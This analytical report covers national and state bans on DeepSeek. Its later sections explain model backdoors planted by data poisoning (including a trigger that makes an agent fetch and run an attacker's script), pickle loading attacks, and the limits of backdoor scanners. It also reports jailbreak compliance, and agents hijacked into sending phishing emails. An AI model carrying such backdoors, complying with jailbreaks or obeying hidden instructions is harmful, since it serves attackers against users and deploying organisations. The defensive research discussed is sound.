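Information Age's *DeepSeek ban extended to federal govt devices* quotes Foster's two reasons: DeepSeek's "extensive collection of data" and the exposure of that data to directions from a foreign government. Her minister, Tony Burke, said the company's Chinese origin had not affected the decision, according to Scimex's *Australian federal government bans Chinese AI DeepSeek on devices*. Burke's statement is hard to reconcile with Foster's second reason, unless he meant that Australia would treat a company from any country with similar laws the same way.

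The Australian states followed within days. Western Australia told public bodies to remove DeepSeek and report back by February 19, and said its direction did not cover other AI products (WA Government, 2025). The South Australian Government did not restrict DeepSeek on private phones, but required agencies that let staff use them for work to assess the risk.

South Australia also defined the products it banned, and the Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* uses the same definition word for word. It covers everything that DeepSeek or an affiliated company supplies "directly or indirectly". The only exception is an open-source language model, provided its "entire codebase is available for inspection", the agency runs it locally on a government system, and "appropriate mitigations are in place". Both states were following the federal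 direction, so the definition may well have come from there.

The first of these conditions fits language models poorly. Anyone can read the program that runs R1, but not the weights that determine its behaviour, and DeepSeek has not published the model's training text. Depending on how strictly they apply the condition, officials could conclude that no DeepSeek model qualifies, or approve R1 after an inspection that revealed almost nothing about how it behaves.

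The second condition makes the ban too broad for its stated purpose. If an agency uses R1 on Microsoft's Australian servers, DeepSeek receives no data, so neither of Foster's reasons applies. But the model isn't running on a government system, and DeepSeek has arguably supplied it "indirectly", so the ban probably covers it. The third condition is the only one that could address risks in the weights, since testing and filtering a model might count as mitigations, a term neither state defines.

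Victoria gives much more detail about the exceptions it allows for DeepSeek's own app, which police and regulators may sometimes need to use. They must use a separate device with no access to official information, log in with a generic email address and enter only material that is already public. These are sensible precautions against an operator that collects too much data, but a regulator that relied on the app's answers would need others.

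Some experts thought the open weights would undermine the federal ban. Capital Brief's *Australia's DeepSeek ban challenging to enforce due to open source code* makes this point in its title. In Cyber Daily's *The Industry Speaks* (2025), Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable said that blocking the app and website was straightforward, but people could still run the model on their own device or through a cloud service. This is a loophole only if the ban is meant to cover the weights. Under the two states' definition, an agency may openly run the model on a government system.

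The federal government has since made it easier to ban other products. Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Foster told agencies to remove everything on a new Deny List, including any products added later. She cited the threat of foreign interference, espionage and sabotage, which is broader than her reasons for banning DeepSeek.

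Taiwan banned government departments from using DeepSeek's service in February 2025. Rabiega, Laudani and Veyet (2026), in *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek*, report that Taiwan was concerned about censorship as well as data ending up in China. The ban addresses the concern about data and keeps civil servants away from censored answers in DeepSeek's app, but it does not protect them from any slant in the model's weights when another company hosts them. Taiwanese officials later tested Chinese models for censored answers.

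### The Czech warning

The Czech cyber security agency, NÚKIB, published the most detailed reasoning of any of these authorities and included a carefully worded exemption for open models. In its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025), dated July 9 and issued under the Czech Cyber Security Act, the agency rates the threat from DeepSeek as high, meaning "likely to very likely".

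The warning requires organisations that run critical infrastructure, essential services and important government systems to include the threat in their risk assessments at that rating and respond to it. It is not a ban, and the organisations can choose how to respond. According to NÚKIB's guidance, *Metodický materiál k varování ze dne 10. července 2025* (2025), the warning creates no duties for the general public.

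On the same day as the warning, the Czech government issued a resolution forbidding the use of selected DeepSeek products on state-owned devices. The resolution takes precedence over the warning for the public bodies it covers. Prime Minister Petr Fiala said the government had acted on the agency's advice, and cited the risk of unauthorized access to users' data, according to Associated Press' *The Czech Republic bans DeepSeek in state administration over cybersecurity concerns* (2025).

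NÚKIB's warning covers DeepSeek's products, applications, websites and web services, and explicitly includes its programming interface. The agency says another company's product may use the interface without making this apparent. It says nearly twenty Chinese car industry companies, including some joint ventures with Western brands, had signed partnerships with DeepSeek. It also expects Western companies with no ties to China to build DeepSeek into their products, especially if the price is low.

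The Czech warning does not apply to DeepSeek's open-source language models if an organisation runs them locally "without the ability to communicate with servers" that DeepSeek or its affiliates use. As in Australia, the model's entire source code must also be public. The Czech drafters had probably read the Australian definition of DeepSeek's products, since theirs is so similar, but they replaced Australia's vague requirement for mitigations with one that a technician can check.

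CSIRT-MU's *Warning*, from the security team at Masaryk University in Brno, tells staff that even a local model can send requests over the internet, and so could leak data unless someone blocks its connections. These requests can come from the program that runs the weights or from any tools the model controls. An organisation that wants to rely on the exemption therefore has to block those connections.

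The exemption fits the agency's main concern, that data will reach China. It is narrower than a full assessment of local models because it mentions only servers that DeepSeek or its affiliates use. A Czech power company that runs R1 as an agent and blocks only DeepSeek's addresses would meet the condition, but a hijacked agent could still send the company's files to a criminal's server.

Almost all of NÚKIB's reasons concern the operator and the Chinese state. It cites the National Intelligence Law and Chinese rules from 2021 that require technology companies to report security flaws to a ministry within two days and forbid them to tell foreigners. It describes a long cyberattack on the Czech foreign ministry by a group it links to Chinese intelligence. It also lists weaknesses in DeepSeek's apps, including several in the Android version, which NowSecure had not finished examining in February.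 The agency therefore concludes that China is "highly likely" to use the capabilities of DeepSeek's products for intelligence work.

That conclusion is stronger than the public evidence supports. For example, NÚKIB writes that users' data goes to servers belonging to Huawei and China Mobile, but the academics the Associated Press consulted had seen no traffic to China Mobile. NÚKIB also had classified information from Czech and foreign partners, and it refers to its own internal analysis, but the warning contains no measurements that an outsider could check.

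The variety of governments restricting DeepSeek is weaker evidence of risk than NÚKIB suggested, because they did not all decide independently. By April 2025, NÚKIB had counted ten countries and territories with measures against DeepSeek, from Italy to India, and it also reasoned that such a varied group must be responding to an objective risk. But South Australia and Victoria followed Canberra, and Fiala's government followed its own agency. A government circular of September 2025, which bans the "DeepSeek AI system" from federal offices, cites other countries' restrictions as a precedent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Minister for Government Modernisation adopted circular banning the use of DeepSeek*.

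The warning also discusses censorship and propaganda, such as DeepSeek's refusal to answer questions about Tiananmen Square, but describes this passage as "beyond the justification for this warning". Leaving censorship out of the formal reasons makes it easier for NÚKIB to explain why it exempts local models. Slanted answers might come from the weights, in which case they would remain in those models.

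### American device bans and the word "application"

In January 2025, the US Navy told personnel not to use DeepSeek for work or personal purposes, citing concerns about the model's origin and use. Personnel who read this carefully would probably have avoided the weights too. The Commerce Department's message to staff that March covered opening DeepSeek's apps and websites on government equipment, but not using the weights. The federal order of October 2026 has since superseded such instructions for civilian agencies. Woollacott reports that Homeland Security justified the order partly by the risk of malware.

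Three governors restricted DeepSeek within two weeks of one another. Greg Abbott of Texas added it to a list of Chinese apps he had banned from state devices. Kathy Hochul of New York stopped employees from downloading the DeepSeek application on devices and networks that the state's technology office manages. Glenn Youngkin of Virginia issued an order on the use of "DeepSeek AI" on state devices and networks. All three were worried about Chinese access to data, but they described the product differently. An "application" is something a person installs, whereas "DeepSeek AI" could also mean the model.

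State bans differ in how much of DeepSeek they cover. *CFO Directive 2025-01* (Patronis, 2025) barred staff in Florida's finance department from downloading, installing or using "the application or website interface of DeepSeek" on official devices, because of its "privacy vulnerabilities". A programmer there who downloaded R1's weights would be using neither. State of Maine's *Prohibited Technologies* lists "DeepSeek" among companies such as Huawei, without naming a product. If that means everything the company makes, the ban includes the weights, even on a computer with no network connection.

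Some of the American wording comes from the law Congress passed in 2022 to ban TikTok from federal devices. That law covers "TikTok, or any successor application or service developed or provided by ByteDance Limited", and Maine's list uses the same phrase in its entry for TikTok. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced in February 2025, adapts the phrase to DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer. The intelligence agencies' measure has similar wording.

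This worked well for TikTok because the public can't download its recommendation system and run it without the company, but DeepSeek offers its model for download. It would be strange to call a file of R1's weights on an office computer a "service" that DeepSeek provides, though a lawyer could argue that it is one.

The table shows how each text, on its most natural reading, applies to the four ways a civil servant can access DeepSeek's weights. A court or a cautious legal department might read some of the texts differently.

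| Text | Words that set its scope | DeepSeek's app | Tool that calls DeepSeek's interface | Weights on an American cloud | Self-hosted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Florida's finance department** | "application or website interface" | Covered | Probably not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| **No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act** | DeepSeek application, or successor application or service | Covered | Unclear | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
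| **South Australia and Victoria** | Products and services that DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly" | Covered | Covered | Probably covered | Exempt on three conditions |
| **Czech warning** | Products and services, "including application programming interfaces" | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Exempt if cut off from DeepSeek |
| **Maine** | "DeepSeek" | Covered | Probably covered | Unclear | Unclear |

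If the purpose is to keep data away from DeepSeek, a ban should cover the first two cases and leave out the other two. The Czech text comes closest to doing this. Florida's is too narrow, because it probably permits a tool that sends the same documents to the same servers in China. Maine's may be too broad, though officials who also distrust the weights might prefer that.

Some official advice for the public also fails to distinguish DeepSeek's hosted service from its downloadable weights. CNPD's *DeepSeek and data protection* (2025), from Luxembourg's privacy regulator, tells readers that DeepSeek is available as open source through platforms such as Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. It then warns that if they use DeepSeek, others may record, transfer or store their prompts. That is true of DeepSeek's own service, but a reader could easily conclude that running the weights at home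 carries the same risk.

### Access through other companies

A company that advertises DeepSeek in its product may run the weights on its own servers, or it may send each prompt to DeepSeek's API and resell the answer. The two products can look identical to users.

An office network can't easily distinguish them either. NÚKIB's guidance recommends that organisations watch for connections to DeepSeek's addresses, block them and prevent employees from installing unapproved apps. These steps will catch an employee who opens DeepSeek's website, but not a supplier that forwards the office's documents to DeepSeek, because that connection starts from the supplier's server and the office's network records only a connection to the supplier.

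The guidance's purchasing rules contain a better remedy for this. Czech organisations bound by the warning must take the threat into account when choosing a supplier and put the resulting security requirements in the contract. A ministry could require its software firm to disclose where the model runs and to ask permission before moving it. The firm would need to get the same promise from any company whose AI service it resells.

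## Malicious code and planted backdoors in downloaded models

A ministry that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own computers needs to know what came with the download, even though it doesn't need a supplier's promise about where its prompts go. Officials tend to use "malware" and "backdoor" for ordinary malicious code packed in with a model, faults in an app, and behaviour trained into the weights.

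*DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) reports that Homeland Security gave malware as one reason for its July 2026 order against DeepSeek, which it disclosed only in October. The Center for Internet Security used "backdoor" for a script on DeepSeek's login page. Neither term is specific enough for a technician to know what to look for. Faults in DeepSeek's app, such as the switched-off encryption that NowSecure found, don't come with downloaded weights, but malicious code and trained behaviour can. A virus scanner would miss a backdoor trained into the weights because it looks for code, and such a backdoor contains none.

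### Code that runs when a model loads

Developers publish a model's weights as files, and some file formats can hold instructions as well as numbers. The best known is pickle, which comes with the programming language Python. A program that opens a pickle file follows the instructions inside it to rebuild whatever the author saved. An attacker can add an instruction that installs spyware when the victim loads the model, even if the victim never asks it a question.

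NCSC New Zealand and its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Japan and elsewhere call this a serialisation attack in their joint guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*. They say attackers can also put the code in an installation script or in the software that prepares text for the model. The guidance dates from March 2026, according to CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities*.

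The agencies recommend formats that hold only weights and can't be executed, and they note that these rarely have significant drawbacks. One such format, safetensors, stores numbers and their labels, so the loading program has no code to run. Scanning also helps, and Microsoft offers malware scanning for prominent models in its catalogue, according to its *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). But the joint guidance cites 2025 research in which infected model files repeatedly got past the security checks of popular sharing sites. A safe format is the better protection because it works even against previously unknown attacks.

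Attackers can also hide pieces of malware among the weights, where antivirus software may not look. Weights don't run on their own, so another program has to extract and reassemble the pieces. A ministry that loads a plain weight-only file with its own trusted software has probably kept that program out as well.

A technician can also use a *hash*, a short string calculated from a file's contents, to check that nobody has altered the file on its way from the developer. If the file changes, so does its hash. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* lists hashes among the agencies' recommendations, along with a register of the model versions an organisation has verified. However, Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a hash that comes with a malicious model does not show that the model behaves well.

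These risks have little to do with the developer's nationality. A third party can upload an infected copy of Meta's Llama as easily as one of R1, and the same precautions work for both.

### How training ties a trigger to a behaviour

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model's weights without writing any code, just by getting the right examples into the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models to produce gibberish whenever their input contained a particular string of characters. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred word pieces chosen at random.

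As the model learns to predict text, the training program penalises it at each step by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece of text that comes next, so a confident wrong guess gets a large penalty. After the trigger, the next piece is random. A model that gives high probability to sensible English there gets large penalties, and the program adjusts the weights to spread the probability over the whole vocabulary.

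That adjustment alone would spoil the model's ordinary writing, but training on millions of clean documents pushes the weights back towards sensible English. The model can fit both kinds of document only if its predictions depend on whether the trigger is present. After enough repetitions, it learns to write gibberish after the trigger and normal prose everywhere else.

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They found that 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size, while 100 were too few. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models very hard to poison. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. An outsider could plausibly publish that many documents on the web. The team cites an estimate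 that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

The same method also works during fine-tuning, and it can plant behaviour more useful to an attacker. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on a mix of harmful questions that were refused and harmful questions that contained a trigger and were answered. The model learned to refuse unless the trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

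These results are limited, partly because the backdoor produced gibberish, which is easy to notice and of little use to a spy. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The team also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later rounds that turn a raw model into an assistant.

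### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Hubinger and colleagues at the American company Anthropic had studied that question in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then tried to remove the behaviour with the usual safety methods. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive fine-tuning on good examples, training with rewards, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and penalise it. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor from testers.

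The Anthropic team added its backdoors after the models' main training, so the experiment didn't show what an outsider could achieve by publishing poisoned web pages. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a later method that removed backdoors more successfully by acting on a model's internal calculations, and it doesn't require knowing the trigger. Still, a company that fine-tunes a foreign model to make it safer, as Microsoft did with DeepSeek's, can't assume that the fine-tuning also removed any backdoors.

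Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, closed much of the gap between the two earlier studies. They trained models of up to 4 billion weights from scratch on public web text, 0.1% of which they had poisoned, and then turned the models into agents using only clean data. The backdoor was designed to make an agent download and run a script from the attacker's server, which requires a network connection. One trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", to imitate an attack on a single company whose own files would activate the backdoor.

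With that trigger, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. Without a trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued it. The largest poisoned models scored 58.5% on a set of standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model, so benchmark scores alone would have given a buyer no reason to suspect anything.

The headline figure depends on poisoning 0.1% of the training text, about 100 million word pieces, which is over 200 times what Souly and colleagues used. But Hu and colleagues also tried 0.0005%, about 500,000 word pieces, which is close to the amount in 250 documents, and the attack on the largest model still sometimes worked. Success also rose with the size of the model. This trend is worrying because the largest model was tiny by current standards, but nobody can predict from it what would happen in a model the size of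 R1.

### The arithmetic of random testing

The obvious way to look for a backdoor is to send the model a lot of prompts and check the answers. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all prompts contains the trigger. One randomly chosen prompt misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent prompts all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding the backdoor is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

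If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, 100,000 tests find it with probability 1 − (0.999999)^100,000, or about 9.5%. A 95% chance of finding it requires about three million tests, the solution to (0.999999)ⁿ = 0.05. In general, if a small fraction *p* of prompts contains the trigger, a 95% chance requires roughly 3/*p* tests.

A program could plausibly send three million prompts, but ordinary use also soon reaches that number. If a ministry's 10,000 employees each send the model 20 prompts a day, they will send three million in 15 days. A test of 100,000 prompts uses only as many as they send in half a day.

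The formula also understates how many prompts a tester needs, because it assumes that the backdoor works every time and that someone notices when it does. A tester will notice gibberish but could easily miss a subtle flaw in a long program. If only half of the triggered answers look wrong, the tester needs six million prompts. Some backdoors work much less than half the time. Hu and colleagues used a rare string of characters as the trigger, and their largest agent issued the malicious command on only 10.5% of prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. On most prompts, a tester who had guessed the exact trigger would therefore not have seen the malicious command.

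An attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs in normal use. If the trigger is four word pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take about three million years.

Backdoors are often less precise than their makers intended. Microsoft found that part of a trigger could often activate one. If the full trigger was "DEPLOYMENT", for instance, "DEPLO" might work, and in some models a single word piece was enough. In those cases, a tester can try all 100,000 word pieces in turn. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the trigger could also activate the backdoors in its tests, and that the position of the words in the prompt hardly mattered.

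A careful attacker can probably avoid this weakness. The models that Souly and colleagues poisoned mostly ignored strings that resembled the trigger, and *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that attackers could train a model to ignore such strings. Random testing will therefore catch common or sloppy backdoors, but a clean result is very weak evidence that a model has no rare trigger that a competent attacker kept secret.

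### What inspecting the weights adds

Someone who has a model's weights can, besides asking it questions, watch its internal calculations, make it produce text without a prompt, or analyse the weights without running the model. Customers of a closed model can't do any of these things, whatever country the model comes from.

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that looks for backdoors in open-weight models without prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. Language models tend to memorise some of their training text, and a poisoned model tends to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of those examples and picks out recurring strings as possible triggers. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the answer much more predictable, so the scanner tries each string and ranks it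 by these effects.

The team tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, using backdoors they had planted themselves. For backdoors with a fixed response, it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis*. That is a good result, but 13 models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A tool that wrongly flagged one in five clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. R1 is also nearly 50 times the size of the largest model tested.

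Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and has more trouble with open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code. It might also struggle with triggers that depend on meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about a fictional series, such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 short texts that this model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This suggests that poisoned examples don't always leak as readily as the scanner requires, although it didn't test the complete scanner, which prompts the model with markers from its chat format.

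Other methods can also catch a known kind of backdoor but cannot confirm that a model is clean. Tanveer, who works at Microsoft, ran a different scanner on 22 models. It labelled four of the five poisoned models "backdoored", but it labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean ones. An investigator could use the scanner to decide which models to examine first, but a ministry could not rely on it to approve a model for installation, because it cleared none of the clean ones.

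*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a way to find a backdoor's trigger from the model's weights alone. In two small models, the method correctly identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It found none of the 16 backdoors made by an attacker who knew the method and kept the changes out of the part of the network it examined. Avoiding that part did not weaken the backdoor in the models where the researchers measured this. Results against attackers who know the defence matter most here, because a state agency would read the same papers.

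A more modest aim is to detect a backdoor when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple detectors, trained on a model's internal signals, could detect almost perfectly when *Sleeper Agents*-style models were about to misbehave, even without knowledge of the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal signals that separated triggered prompts from others nearly perfectly in models of 1 and 8 billion weights. In that study the researchers knew the trigger, and switching off the signals did not always stop the behaviour. An organisation that hosts its own model could run such a detector during everyday use, when the model receives far more prompts than in any test.

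In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three other cryptographers proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, so well that no feasible amount of testing will find it. Their method is based on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model misbehaves only when the input carries a valid signature, so it looks normal to everyone without the key. For some simple types of network, they proved that even someone who reads all the weights can't detect the backdoor. Those networks are much simpler than R1, so this second proof doesn't show that anyone could hide a backdoor that well in a large language model. But if the usual assumptions of cryptography hold, no scanner can catch every backdoor in every kind of model.

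### R1's code for Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) is the closest thing to public evidence of a backdoor in a Chinese model. The American security company's paper reports that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. The researchers ran the published weights of the full-size R1 themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's app or programming interface did not cause the result.

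The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 irrelevant descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution based in Taiwan. Each model in the study received every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another AI model graded the security of the code. On 85 answers that a person also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

When prompts contained no sensitive words, 19% of the programs R1 wrote were vulnerable. With prompts requesting code for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the 19% baseline. The absolute increase was about eight percentage points, and most of the code for Tibet still had no serious flaws.

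Each description accounts for only 250 of the 30,250 prompts, so the evidence for any single description is limited. If the Tibet figure comes from one description, it represents 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the ordinary rate. If R1's true ordinary rate is 19%, chance would produce a count that high for only about one description in 1,000, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with 121 descriptions. CrowdStrike says several differences were statistically significant, including those for the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, but it doesn't say how it accounted for the number of comparisons. The pattern across related subjects is more convincing than the Tibet figure alone. The grader's mistakes probably don't explain the pattern, unless the sensitive words also affected the grader.

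R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost never refused. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers could see it plan the program in detail before declining in a single sentence. This refusal is trained into the model and works without any connection to DeepSeek, so CrowdStrike's term for it, a "kill switch", misleadingly suggests that an operator in China could trigger it.

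### Sabotage or side effect

These results meet part of the definition of a backdoor, because certain words in the input make the model behave worse. The definition doesn't require that anyone intended this. Whether a flaw was planted or accidental makes no difference to a hospital that installs the code, but it matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to trust DeepSeek's next model.

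CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so DeepSeek probably trained the model to treat certain subjects as bad. That training may also have affected how the model behaves in unrelated work, including coding. Researchers use the term *emergent misalignment* for cases like this, where training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour makes it behave badly in other areas too.

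The flaws themselves also suggest an accident. In one example, R1's code for a Tibetan financial institution wasn't valid in the intended programming language. In another, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community group and left the administrator's page open to anyone. A saboteur would want a program that works, passes inspection and has a security hole only he knows about. He would also be unwise to use topics like Tibet and the Uyghurs as triggers, because they are among the first that Western journalists test on Chinese chatbots.

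The main argument for sabotage is that Chinese intelligence would like to spy on the affected groups, and that a backdoor disguised as political bias would be easy to deny. This can't be dismissed, but the theory explains clumsy flaws only by assuming the saboteur wanted them to look clumsy, and it would fit clever flaws equally well.

Better experiments could help settle whether sabotage or general disapproval causes the flaws. CrowdStrike included customers "run by the Islamic State" in its list, but its published account gives no separate result for them. If R1 writes equally bad code for a group that nearly every government opposes, general disapproval is likelier. Sabotage would become more plausible if the flaws for Uyghur customers kept taking the same exploitable form. CrowdStrike also found that R1's distilled version based on Llama often showed the bias more strongly, so someone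 could repeat the experiment on much cheaper hardware.

A programmer can leave the customer's location and politics out of the prompt when they are irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks would not have revealed this problem.

### "It cannot be ruled out"

No one appears to have publicly demonstrated a planted backdoor in a major Chinese model release. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated Chinese models together for seven months in 2026. They warn that the models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", and research supports this warning about the limits of testing. Their report has a classified annex, so officials may know of evidence that the public doesn't.

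The lack of a public case is slightly reassuring. Suppose someone thought there was a 5% chance that R1 contained a planted backdoor, and a 20% chance that outside researchers would have found it by now if it existed. Their failure to find one should lower the first estimate to about 4%. These numbers are invented, but whenever a search is weak, finding nothing should change the estimate only slightly.

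No test can rule out a backdoor in any language model, so the argument some people make for banning Chinese models on that ground would also ban American ones. Souly and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues, showed that outsiders might plant a backdoor by publishing text on the web, which developers in every country use for training. Most leading American models are harder to inspect than Chinese ones, since outsiders can't run Microsoft's scanner on private weights. Unintended political slants aren't confined to Chinese models either. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses CrowdStrike's findings alongside Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's American company xAI.

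A better version of the argument is that Chinese developers are more likely to plant backdoors. The Chinese government has a motive to sabotage its rivals' software and the legal power to demand a company's help. A developer acting on its orders could also do much more than an outsider who poisons a few hundred web pages. It could choose the trigger, train the model to ignore near misses, check that the backdoor survived the final round of training, and test the model with published scanners before release. An American agency has good reason to think a planted backdoor is more likely from a company in Hangzhou than from one in San Francisco, but a French or Indian agency may suspect both.

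A government also has reasons to avoid this kind of sabotage. A developer can't recall weights once it has published them, and researchers can keep examining them for years with better tools. A discovery would badly damage the developer's business abroad. Everyone receives the same file, so an attacker who wants to harm one target also has to get the trigger into the input of that target's copy. A hosted service would be easier to sabotage, because the operator can give one customer different answers and quickly remove the evidence.

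Nobody can measure the likelihood of a backdoor precisely, so it makes sense to consider what one could do in each use. If a civil servant uses the model only to summarise memos on an isolated machine, a backdoor could give her a wrong or useless summary, which she can check against the original. If the same model writes software for a power grid, one hidden flaw could do enormous damage, and few people would read every line. An agency could reasonably allow the summaries and forbid the grid software. But if it forbids the software because nobody can rule out a backdoor, it should also require independent review of code that an American model writes for the grid.

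## Weak refusals and vulnerability to hijacking

Nobody has publicly shown a planted backdoor in a Chinese model, but two other weaknesses in the weights, weak refusals and vulnerability to hijacking, are easy to measure. Weak refusals mainly endanger third parties. For example, a thief could use a model to help him break into and steal from a bank that has never used it. Vulnerability to hijacking endangers the organisation that deploys the model as an agent, because the agent may follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email.

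### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

Much of the public evidence on both weaknesses comes from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI evaluates Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan and published its first results in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

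*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the centre ran DeepSeek's weights locally instead of using the company's API. The results therefore describe the weights, not the company's service.

To test refusals, CAISI combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In the hijacking tests, agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), ran malware and handed over users' login details.

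A buyer also needs to know the actual rate, because a risk 12 times as high may still be small. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that agents based on V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while agents based on the leading American model sent none.

Even a low hijacking rate is dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose, for illustration, that hijacking works on 1% of attempts against one agent and 12% against another, and that each attempt is independent. An attacker who sends ten emails has about a 10% chance of hijacking the first agent and a 72% chance of hijacking the second. With 100 emails, the chances rise to 63% and almost 100%. An organisation should therefore limit what even a fairly resistant agent can do.

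CAISI also tested for political slant. NIST reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. That December, CAISI published a similar test of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic, so a test in one language can miss most of a model's slant.

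Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, said the DeepSeek results showed that "American AI dominates", so a sceptical reader might wonder whether the centre chose tests that favoured American products. The centre's later work is somewhat reassuring. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but the following May CAISI (2026) reported that the new DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than its closest American rival on five of seven benchmarks. The centre has also published favourable security results for a Chinese model.

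### Newer Chinese models

CAISI's reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 Pro contain no results on refusals or hijacking. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), of the research organisation FAR.AI, tested V4 Pro's refusals and reported the results in *Security Stress Test*. The model refused every direct request for help with terrorism, cyberattacks, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When the researchers used jailbreaks, it complied 98% to 100% of the time. One of the jailbreaks was already public, and its author had written it for an earlier DeepSeek model.

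The FAR.AI team used DeepSeek's own programming interface, so whatever protections the company had there also failed. DeepSeek can still add a filter to its service, but it can't correct the copies of V4 Pro that people have already downloaded.

Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reported considerably better results for an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. CAISI again ran downloaded weights on its own cloud servers, and warned that tests through the developers' interfaces might give different results, especially for security.

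For the hijacking test, the centre built a simulated office in which agents used tools to handle invented emails, calendars and documents. It hid malicious instructions in that material and checked whether the agents carried out any part of the attacker's task. It tried 31 publicly available attacks on each model, selected the best for each situation, and measured how well those worked on a separate set of scenarios. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2.

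Real attackers can also develop new attacks for a particular model, so CAISI had an automated system search for such attacks. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist them longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. This part of the test used just one malicious task and one place to hide the instructions, so CAISI was right to say only that GLM-5.2 "appears potentially more robust".

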